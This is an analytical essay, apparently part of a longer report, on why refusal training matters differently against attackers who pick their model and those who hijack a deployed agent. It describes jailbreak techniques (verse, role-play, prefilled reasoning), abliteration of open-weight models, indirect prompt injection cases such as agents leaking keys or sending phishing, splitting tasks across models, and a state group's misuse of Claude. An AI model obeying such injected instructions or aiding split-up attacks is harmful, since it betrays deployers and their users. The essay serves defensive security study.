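# Misuse by attackers who choose their model and hijacking of a model someone else has deployed

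## Two kinds of attacker and the terms needed to compare them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on request. The companies that develop them also train them to refuse some requests. How much this training improves safety depends on what an attacker wants, as two hypothetical criminals illustrate.

One criminal wants to write malware but lacks the skill, so he asks a language model for help. If the model declines, he can reword the request or try another model. The other criminal can program well. She wants to get into a particular software company, which has an AI model review every code change that outsiders propose. The model holds a key to the company's private code so that it can do these reviews. She submits a change containing hidden instructions for the model, hoping it will paste the key into a public comment.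 If the model ignores the instructions, she can't try another model, because no other model has the key.

This section calls the attacker who chooses his model the malware writer, and the one who hijacks a deployed model the credential thief. If a model refuses the malware writer, he can try another, but the credential thief is limited to the model someone else deployed, so a refusal may end her attack. Teaching models to refuse may well matter more against her for that reason. But she asks the model to paste a line of text into a comment, which isn't obviously harmful, and the training that makes a model refuse to write malware may not make it refuse her request. Whether it does depends on what that training consists of.

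### How a model learns to refuse

To build a language model, a developer first pre-trains it, which means adjusting a network of numerical weights, often random at the start, on an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next word well. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), an introduction to the field by an internet security engineer, notes that a pre-trained model is generally not much use on its own. The developer then fine-tunes it into a product using far less material, in the form of sample conversations for the model to imitate or answers it has written, which human or AI reviewers judge.

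Refusal training belongs to this later stage, when the model already has the skill to produce harmful material. It teaches the model to decline requests it judges harmful, whoever makes them, but does not remove the skill. As Rescorla points out, producing forbidden material is much the same kind of work as producing permitted material, so a capable model can do both and, without special measures, would try to help with either.

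Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in several ways, which they usually combine. The simplest is to write example answers, pairing harmful requests with suitable refusals and requests that merely sound alarming with helpful answers, and then adjust the weights until the model's own answers resemble the examples. Preference training uses comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, a reviewer marks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. If reviewers keep preferring a refusal to a working piece of malware, the model becomes more likely to refuse. A more recent method starts from a written policy on what the model should help with and what it should decline. The developer trains the model to reason through each request against that policy before it answers, often in text that the user never sees. Developers hope this will help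 the model handle requests unlike any in its examples, because it has also learned some of the reasons behind the rules.

Training gives a model a tendency, which is less firm than a rule in ordinary software. Rescorla stresses that nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave on a new input, even one very close to its training material, and that the same prompt can get different answers on different days. Models therefore sometimes refuse innocent requests, and users learn to rephrase and try again, which is also the first thing the malware writer will do.

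A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Simply rephrasing the request can be enough. Rescorla mentions researchers who got past several models' refusals by turning the request into verse, and others who asked the model to play a character who would comply. He expects developers and attackers to keep countering each other for the foreseeable future, and doubts that jailbreaking will become hard any time soon, if ever.

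Besides training the model to refuse some requests, developers of commercial chatbots run filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and can block either. A filter may itself be an AI system, but it is not part of the model it checks. To the user, a blocked answer looks much like a refused one. But the filter runs on a server and the trained refusal is in the model's weights, so different people can remove them.

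### Hosted models and open weights

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights secret and sells remote access through a chat window or an interface that other programs can call. A malware writer who uses such a model relies on the developer's machines and is subject to the developer's terms. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model privately and retrain it. Rescorla names DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as good examples of open-weight models, and judges the best open models generally less capable than the best closed ones.

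Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the filters. The trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model he downloaded, but fine-tuning added them and more fine-tuning can remove them. With current models, Rescorla writes, this is fairly straightforward and reduces the model's ability only a little, and versions with the refusals already removed circulate widely. A developer can't recall a model after releasing it. The malware writer's alternatives therefore include models that someone else has already modified not to refuse.

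None of this helps the credential thief directly. The software company might well have picked an open-weight model to review its code, but the copy that holds the key runs on the company's computers. She cannot retrain that copy from outside, so she has to influence it through what it reads.

### How an agent reads and acts

A model that only answers questions has no keys. The company's code reviewer is an agent, a model that uses tools in repeated steps and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Rescorla explains how this works using an assistant that books meetings. An ordinary program called the wrapper sits between the user and the model. It passes the user's request to the model with a list of the available tools and what each does. If the model needs a tool, it replies with specially structured text that names one, such as the tool for checking a colleague's calendar.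 The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model without involving the user. The model reads the calendar, requests the invitation tool, and so on until it writes an ordinary reply, which the wrapper passes to the user.

The model itself only writes text, and the wrapper turns some of that text into actions. A tool may only fetch the weather, or it may run any command on the user's computer with the user's own permissions. The deployer is the person or organisation that picks the model, connects it to data and tools, and is responsible for what it does. The model's delegated authority is the set of accounts, credentials, tools and permissions that the deployer gives it. For the code reviewer, this includes the key to the private code and the right to post comments.

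The thief exploits the way the agent takes in text. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, builders of current agents generally have to combine their own trusted instructions and the material for the task into a single input. The code reviewer therefore receives the company's standing instructions, the proposed change and the contents of any file it has opened as one continuous text, with the thief's hidden lines somewhere in the middle.

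In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no firm way to tell instructions from data. A database keeps commands and stored data apart by processing them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, but in his view they are then imposing a distinction between "instruction" and "data" that the underlying technology does not make.

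His illustration is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds a line of hidden text asking for a recommendation to interview, and the model obeys the line instead of assessing it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an email, web page, file or tool result so that a model reading it will carry them out. The problem with the candidate's line is mainly its provenance, meaning where the instruction came from and so whether its author had the right to give it. The content could be acceptable, since a recruiter might properly tell the system to recommend someone for interview. Injection resistance here means a model's tendency not to follow such instructions, whether or not they look harmful. Developers can train for it separately from refusals.

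### Model choosers and hijackers

The malware writer is a model chooser who wants a model's skill and can get it from any model he can reach, hosted or open-weight. The credential thief is a hijacker. She wants the access that someone else's deployed model has, so she must subvert that model. Three questions distinguish the two kinds of attacker.

| Question | Model chooser | Hijacker |
|---|---|---|
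| What does the attacker want? | Skill: working code, know-how, persuasive text | Delegated authority: accounts, keys and tools |
| Which models would serve? | Any model that is good enough | The model that holds the access |
| Whose permissions does the model use? | The attacker's own | Those of the deployer or the deployer's users |
| Running example | The malware writer | The credential thief |

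An attack that uses an agent can come from either kind of attacker. A criminal who downloads a model, connects it to his own hacking tools and runs it against strangers' networks is using an agent, but he is still a model chooser because he deploys the agent himself and delegates his own authority to it. If the model refuses, he can switch to another and keep the same tools.

In a test of agent hijacking, CAISI's staff planted instructions where agents would come across them during ordinary office work. One told the agent to forward a login code to a stranger. Another told it to email out the largest files in the user's cloud drive, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Any script with access to the mailbox could forward the code, so the attacker gains that access from the model rather than any skill.

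Other hijacks use the model's skill as well as its access. Another task in the same set had the agent find everyone the user was due to meet that day and send each of them a phishing email with their name in it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) turned Microsoft's Bing Chat against its own user. They planted text instructing the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. In one session the chatbot asked about plans for tomorrow, then about work, and when the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked about pen names. A hijacker can therefore gain a model's skill along with its access. But the attacker could have found similar conversational skill in many other models, and only this one was already talking to the journalist.

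The answers to the three questions can also conflict. Suppose the malware writer steals a stranger's login to a hosted chatbot to write his malware. He is using someone else's permissions, but he wants the model's skill and any other capable model would do, so he belongs with the choosers. When the answers conflict, an attacker should be classified by which models would serve his purpose, because the comparison is about where he can go after a refusal. By the same test, a hijacker can have a little of the chooser's freedom. A thief who would be happy with any company's keys can look for a company whose agent is easier to fool.

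### Where the distinction came from

Computer security had a name for this kind of hijacking long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it write to a statistics file in a system directory, they gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

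Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the engineers, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He considers the obvious repairs and rejects them all. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse every file in the system directory, because someone with proper access might want output there. Banning the name of the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed. On the question of blame, Hardy remarks that the code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence.

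The code reviewer closely resembles the compiler in this story. A model that can only read strangers' code is a poor target, but it becomes a good one when the company gives it the key. Even a careful check of the customer's request for harmful content would not have saved the billing file, because "Put my notes in this file" contains nothing harmful. The request was dangerous because the compiler wrote to the file with its own authority rather than the customer's.

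The comparison fails when it comes to fixing the problem. Hardy proposed that programs should pass around capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A customer could then give the compiler only rights the customer already had, so the confusion could not arise. David C agrees that language models are confused deputies and adds that they are "inherently confusable". An engineer can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a language model, he argues, one can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk, in his view, should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

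The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), the running collection of his posts on the subject, credits Riley Goodside with raising the problem first. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. His standard example is a translation service built from one line of instructions followed by whatever the customer types. A customer who types a new instruction instead of text to translate may get back a pirate poem. The attacker here is the service's own user, and nobody is harmed.

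In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues examined prompt injection by someone other than the model's user. They observed that, until then, injection had mostly involved individuals attacking their own copy of a model or a public one such as ChatGPT. Once an application fetched web pages or opened emails, an outsider could reach other people's systems by leaving text where the model would find it. They named this indirect prompt injection. Their distinction between attacking one's own session and attacking a stranger's is close to the one between choosers and hijackers.

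To show that it could work, they built mock applications on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003, with simulated tools for searching, fetching pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. A planted email got the mock mail assistant to forward that email to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. An instruction planted in the notes took effect again in a later session, when the user asked the assistant to look up the previous conversation. They also attacked two real products. Bing Chat often followed instructions they had hidden on a web page it was reading. GitHub's code-completion tool was harder to attack, and injections that worked in small examples were much less effective inside larger programs. These demonstrations, all on systems from early 2023, were chosen to show what is possible and don't indicate how often such attacks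 would succeed.

A year later many people were using "prompt injection" for any trick played on a model, and Willison (2024) objected in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety training and filters, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on the model. Prompt injection works because the application joins trusted and untrusted text, and an attack that doesn't involve this joining is not prompt injection by his definition.

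Willison cared about the terms because the two attacks carry different stakes. He thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, a model might help somebody commit a crime they could not have managed alone, though he had not heard of a real case. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can reach, and an assistant that reads and sends a person's email can reach a great deal. He also warned that a company might buy a product that detects "prompt injection" and find that its makers had trained it on jailbreaks. Such a product could well catch a roundabout request for a napalm recipe but miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address.

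His low estimate of the importance of jailbreaks is now out of date. In July 2026 Rescorla wrote that existing models were already capable of mounting sophisticated cyber attacks, so a malware writer stands to gain far more from a compliant model than in 2024. The point about the sales figures still holds, because it does not depend on how capable models are.

The term closest to "hijacker" comes from CAISI, part of the US government. It uses "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection aimed at agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent is likely to read and the agent then does something harmful that its user never intended. Official classifications now also separate misuse from hijacking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which, according to the OECD's summary, puts misuse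 violations, direct and indirect prompt injection, and the security of agents under separate headings. Rescorla likewise lists malicious customers and malicious external data as different sources of trouble.

### Why the technique does not identify the attacker

A hijacker who can talk to the model directly can use a jailbreak as well as an injection. Much writing on the subject nevertheless conflates the distinction between choosers and hijackers with the one between jailbreaks and injections. The malware writer and the credential thief do fit the pattern of choosers using jailbreaks and hijackers using injections.

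Suppose a bank deploys a customer chatbot that can look up accounts, waive fees and move money. A customer types a long story that casts the chatbot in a role where the usual restrictions do not apply, then asks for the details of somebody else's account. She is an authorised user, and if the model has learned to refuse requests for other people's private data, her trick is a jailbreak by any ordinary definition. But she can't switch to a more permissive model, because only this one can open the bank's accounts, so she is a hijacker who uses a jailbreak. CAISI's term "agent hijacking" would not cover her, because it refers only to indirect attacks and she has planted nothing in a web page or a file.

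She fits both of Willison's categories. Her words go into the same prompt as the bank's instructions, so she is injecting as well. Willison concedes that the categories overlap, partly because many restrictions on a chatbot exist only in instructions that the application's developer has placed before the conversation, not in the trained model. Suppose she wants a fee waived, and the bank has told the chatbot to waive fees only for people who have been customers for at least ten years. The model wasn't trained to treat waiving a fee as harmful, so if she talks the chatbot into it, she has overridden the bank's instruction without overcoming any trained refusal.

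Conversely, a model chooser can take the hijacker's route, through material that the model is only supposed to look at. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, it ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed one that it read on a web page. Someone who only wanted a forbidden answer could therefore have put the jailbreak on his own page and asked Bing Chat to read it. He would still be a model chooser, because another chatbot's answer would suit him just as well.

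Attackers can also combine the techniques. The same researchers put jailbreak-style text inside the injected page to make Bing Chat produce false summaries. They also describe attackers who trick a user into pasting a hostile prompt into the chat. The instruction then comes from the one person entitled to instruct the model, so a model that checked only who was typing would not detect the attack.

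## What refusals achieve when the attacker can pick the model

A malware writer who has been refused can switch to another hosted model or to an open-weight one, with its refusals intact or removed, or he can have the same model do only the innocent parts of the job. The refusal sets him back by the difference between what the model would have done for him and the best help he can get another way, plus the time, money and risk involved in getting it. That setback is almost nothing if another model is just as good and easy to reach, but it could be large if the refusing model is far ahead of the rest.

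### Asking a different model

Hosted models don't all refuse the same things. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, joined CAISI in examining Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the testers attack computer systems without pushback. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also measured its skill at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a way in. The test gives a model a known flaw and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading US models 76.2%, so an attacker who switched to it would have had a compliant but much weaker assistant.

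Refusals by downloaded models do little more to stop an attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when the testers wanted it to work out, without the source code, what a program does. It complied after they asked again a few times.

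Z.ai took more care over its next model, GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This doesn't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). A role-playing prompt worked in 64% of attempts and writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

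The same techniques all failed against Claude. Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. They also tested Claude with its full safeguards, which may well include filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

### Removing the refusals

An attacker who has the weights can remove most of a model's refusals instead of getting around them each time. Fasano and colleagues also did this to GLM-5.3 using abliteration, which finds the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and changes the weights to suppress it. Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. Afterwards it refused 6% of them, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back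 in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

The malware writer can download a model that someone else has altered from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, so his main difficulty is hardware. Tom's Hardware points out that running the full GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. The Flash version is lighter and still capable. Anthropic's researchers used it to combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. But that was the price on Z.ai's own servers, where Z.ai could in principle see what a customer was doing.

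### Splitting the work between models

An attacker who switches models after a refusal gives up the skill of the model that refused. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that he can still use some of that skill. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult part to a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and the easy part to a weaker model that will do as he asks. He doesn't have to jailbreak the frontier model because nothing he sends it is harmful.

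Others had already argued that a single censored model could carry out some harmful tasks if they were split into innocent pieces. Jones and colleagues added a second, compliant model and measured the result. In their formal description, the attacker has a set of models and a test for whether an output achieves his goal. At each turn he looks at everything produced so far, then picks a model and writes it a prompt. He wins when an output passes the test, and loses if none has passed after a fixed number of turns. With only one model in the set, this is ordinary misuse. The attacker's own abilities must also be limited, since someone who can write malware unaided gains nothing from combining models.

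The researchers tried two methods. In one, manual decomposition, a person decides how to divide the job. One task was to write a working program with a particular security flaw, which an attacker might then slip into an open-source project. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of Anthropic's three Claude 3 models, wrote a secure program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and a weaker model then added the flaw. The researchers tested this on 100 programming questions, with three possible flaws for each. Another task was to make realistic images of naked people in specified scenes. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew the scene with clothed people, and the open model Stable Diffusion edited the picture to make them naked.

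Automated decomposition is for tasks that a person can't easily divide. The weaker model generates three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the frontier model solves them, and the weaker model uses the solutions as worked examples. The researchers tested this on 130 requests for hacking scripts.

They also tested each model alone to check that the gain came from combining models. Each model tried the job from a single prompt and, separately, by doing all the steps itself, except DALL-E 3, which had only the single prompt because it could not edit images. The table gives the better of each model's solo results. The frontier model is Claude 3 Opus for code and scripts and DALL-E 3 for images.

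| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model alone | Frontier model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
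| Hacking script | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude image, ordinary activity | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Nude image, unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Nude image, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The models failed on their own for different reasons. Opus refused at least 96% of the requests for hacking scripts, while the Mistral and Mixtral models answered 99% of the time but usually got the script wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, sometimes answered. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8% when it first solved related harmless tasks itself, so splitting a task can help an attacker even with a single model, if that model refuses inconsistently.

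The last task, also automated, was to write tweets that would lower a particular person's opinion of a politician. The researchers paired Opus with Mistral 7B. The combination improved on the single models by 5% when the tweets had one target and by 33% when they had to work on two targets at once. GPT-4 simulated the targets, using tweets from accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation.

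GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions and hacking tasks, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large jumps. The researchers made only limited attempts to jailbreak the frontier models and suspect that stronger jailbreaks would have worked on some tasks. Better refusal training doesn't help against splitting, because even a model that refused every harmful request would still write the sound program. Splitting would therefore matter more if jailbreaks stopped working.

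Later work found that an attacker can use a guarded frontier model to make a weaker model more capable. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, asked guarded frontier models harmless questions related to dangerous chemistry, then fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers. They estimate that this closed roughly 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. An attacker whom the frontier model refuses can therefore build a better substitute than any existing model that would comply.

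### How far behind the substitutes are

Even so, refusals leave an attacker worse off if the substitute model lags the frontier, and this is the main case for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

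AISI's July 2026 study looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing deep expertise, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The open models of January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the lag had shrunk. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking. A refusal to help with a biological weapon might delay an attacker for more or less time than these figures suggest.

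Other estimates for hacking are close to AISI's. The firm Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model. These studies used different tests, so the later, larger figure doesn't show that open models are falling behind again. The newsletter Interconnects AI adds that such comparisons often run models in simple standard software, without the coding tools they trained with, so an attacker who uses better tools might see a different gap.

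How much a lag of several months limits an attacker depends on which abilities frontier models gained in that time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, when Fasano and colleagues published their tests, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up. It produced working Chrome exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. An attacker who had to use GLM-5.3 would have lost fewer than two successes per hundred attempts, though a few months earlier he would have lost far more. On another of Anthropic's tests, in which a model has to take full control of a running program, Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.3 4%, while GLM-5.2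 and Kimi K3 never succeeded.

Anthropic gave defenders those months by restricting access to Mythos Preview, which is a stronger measure than training it to refuse. Refusals on a model that anyone can use might gain similar time, but only if they hold up while a great many people try to bypass them.

Frontier models have since improved again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported on a tougher simulated network, into which AISI had not deliberately built any route of attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than intended. But if open models still trail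 by about half a year, an attacker probably can't yet download one that would do as well, so the safeguards on the Astra models are, for now, blocking a capability he can't get elsewhere.

### Cost, delay and the risk of being caught

Switching models often saves the attacker money. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Delay is also a weak deterrent if he only has to repeat a request or download a model that someone else has already altered. The costs become serious if he needs one of the largest open models and wants to run it privately.

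The malware writer has more to fear from detection than from refusal. A company that hosts its own model can monitor users, filter what they send and receive, ban them, and improve its safeguards when someone gets past them. A user who keeps rewording a refused request gives the company more chances to notice him. The company can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machine, so a refusal that sends the malware writer to a private copy also ends its chance of catching him. The company would be better off if he stayed and kept trying, provided it was watching and he kept failing.

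### What attackers have done

In the best-documented case, the attackers did not look for the model least likely to refuse, as this section has so far assumed attackers do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI.

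A state-backed group could presumably have run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it chose Claude, a hosted model with refusals. It told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and divided the attacks into small tasks that looked routine. Jones and colleagues had studied much the same kind of splitting, but here one model did all the tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

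The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that refusals alone don't stop a determined attacker. But the group put up with refusals and the risk of exposure to use Claude, which suggests that the gap between models mattered to it. By AISI's measure, the open models of the time were six to ten months behind on hacking. Monitoring stopped the campaign after refusals had failed, and Anthropic could not have monitored a model running on the group's own machines.

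Google's threat intelligence group described attackers making both choices, also in November 2025. After Gemini refused one hacker with links to China, the hacker claimed to be in a hacking competition and got help. The Russian group APT28 used malware that asked an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family for commands and ran them on victims' computers. Writing such short commands hardly requires a frontier model, so APT28 probably lost little by using an open one.

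These cases can't show how common switching is, because AI companies mostly see the attackers who use their services. Someone who runs an abliterated model at home leaves no record with its developer. Published cases would be skewed towards hosted models even if most attackers had switched to models they run themselves.

### A small obstacle or useful time

The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks guarded frontier models are the wrong thing to worry about. In his view, most of the criminal economy could change a great deal once criminals can privately run agents that are good enough to help with many ordinary stages of an attack, even without a model that can do one especially hard thing. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, but that needn't matter to a criminal whose job it can do. A lead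 at the frontier only protects against jobs that the frontier model can do and the substitute can't. The malware writer wants fairly ordinary malware, so by late 2026 a refusal from the best closed model probably hinders him very little. It would be a bigger obstacle to someone trying to break into a network as well protected as AISI's latest one.

For attacks of that difficulty, the value of refusals depends on what defenders do with the extra months. Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If he is right, hospitals need the extra time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, puts more weight on how open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2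 to help defend itself against an intrusion, and he thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop many more.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. Earlier in the autumn, he had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but mostly as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new level of risk. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October, he still largely holds this view but is nervous about it, and he now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word given the expensive repair work ahead.

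One of Lambert's examples is an exploit that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3. It lets a web page copy files from the computer of anyone who visits it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to the page, which he takes as a reminder that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack. The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

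## The argument that refusals count for more when the model is fixed

The malware writer can answer a refusal by turning to the next best model, but the credential thief can't, because only the company's code reviewer holds the key. The argument that refusals matter more against her has four premises:

1. She can't substitute another model for the one that refuses.
2. She needs the authority attached to this model, such as its key and its right to post comments.
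3. The model has to decide to act before she gets what she wants.
4. Refusal training lowers the chance that the model will do as she asks.

If all four are true, anything that makes the model less likely to obey her makes her less likely to succeed, and she can't make up for it elsewhere. The same change might not hinder the malware writer at all.

The model's decision matters in the code reviewer's case because the wrapper runs whatever tool the model names and people seldom check afterwards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and the full record of its tool calls is usually too long and complicated for a person to inspect properly. The model's decision may therefore be the last one before the key becomes public. It would matter less if the company also had a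 filter that blocked comments containing keys.

The premise about refusal training is the weakest of the four, because the thief's requests don't look harmful. The rest of the argument can still proceed if we assume that the training lowers the thief's chances at least somewhat.

### Total harm and the value of the next improvement

"Matter more" can refer to all the harm that refusals prevent, or to the extra harm that better refusals would prevent. One would measure the total by comparing today's model with the same model without any refusal training, and the extra by comparing today's model with a slightly more resistant version. A developer deciding where to spend the next month of work needs to know how much extra harm better refusals would prevent.

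An example with invented numbers shows why one model's refusals can matter little to an attacker who chooses his model. Give each model a usefulness for his task, from 0 to 1, and a compliance, which is the fraction of his requests it fulfills. He picks the model with the highest product of the two that he can find. Suppose a frontier model has a usefulness of 1.0 and a compliance of 0.05, so it scores 0.05. An open-weight model with its refusals removed has a usefulness of 0.8 and a compliance of 1.0, so it scores 0.8. He uses the open-weight model, and he still gets 0.8 if the frontier developer halves its model's compliance to 0.025.

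A hijacker of that same frontier model cannot fall back on an open model. Her chance of success on each try halves, from 0.05 to 0.025.

If the best open model is much worse, with a usefulness of only 0.2, the chooser gets 0.2, and halving the frontier model's compliance still makes no difference to him. But the refusals have already reduced what he gets from 1.0 to 0.2, because without them he would be using the frontier model. The table gives all three cases, assuming that a model with no refusal training always complies.

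| Attacker | Without refusals | With current refusals | After halving compliance | Total prevented | Prevented by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser, open model at 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chooser, open model at 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hijacker, per try | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

These figures leave out how many attackers there are and how much damage each would do. If the chooser wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people and the hijacker wants one company's key, refusals could easily prevent more total harm from choosers than from hijackers. These omissions affect the result for further hardening less, because a gain of zero remains zero however much damage an attack would do.

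It is zero, though, only when the frontier model is already the chooser's worse option. Suppose the frontier model complied half the time and the open model were worth 0.2. The chooser would use the frontier model and get 0.5, and halving its compliance would cut that to 0.25. Halving it again would bring the frontier model down to 0.125, but he would switch to the open model and get 0.2. Hardening therefore reduces what choosers get only until the model is no better for them than its best substitute, which may well be another company's frontier model with weaker refusals. Hardening beyond that point still reduces what a hijacker gets.

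Researchers commonly assume that an attacker has access to both kinds of model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also assumes he has weaker open models without guardrails and stronger guarded ones. Judging him by the better of the two understates what he can do, because he can also split the work between them. When Jones and colleagues tested this with planted security flaws, four of the five weaker models did best when paired with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest guarded model, even though Opus did only the harmless part of the job.

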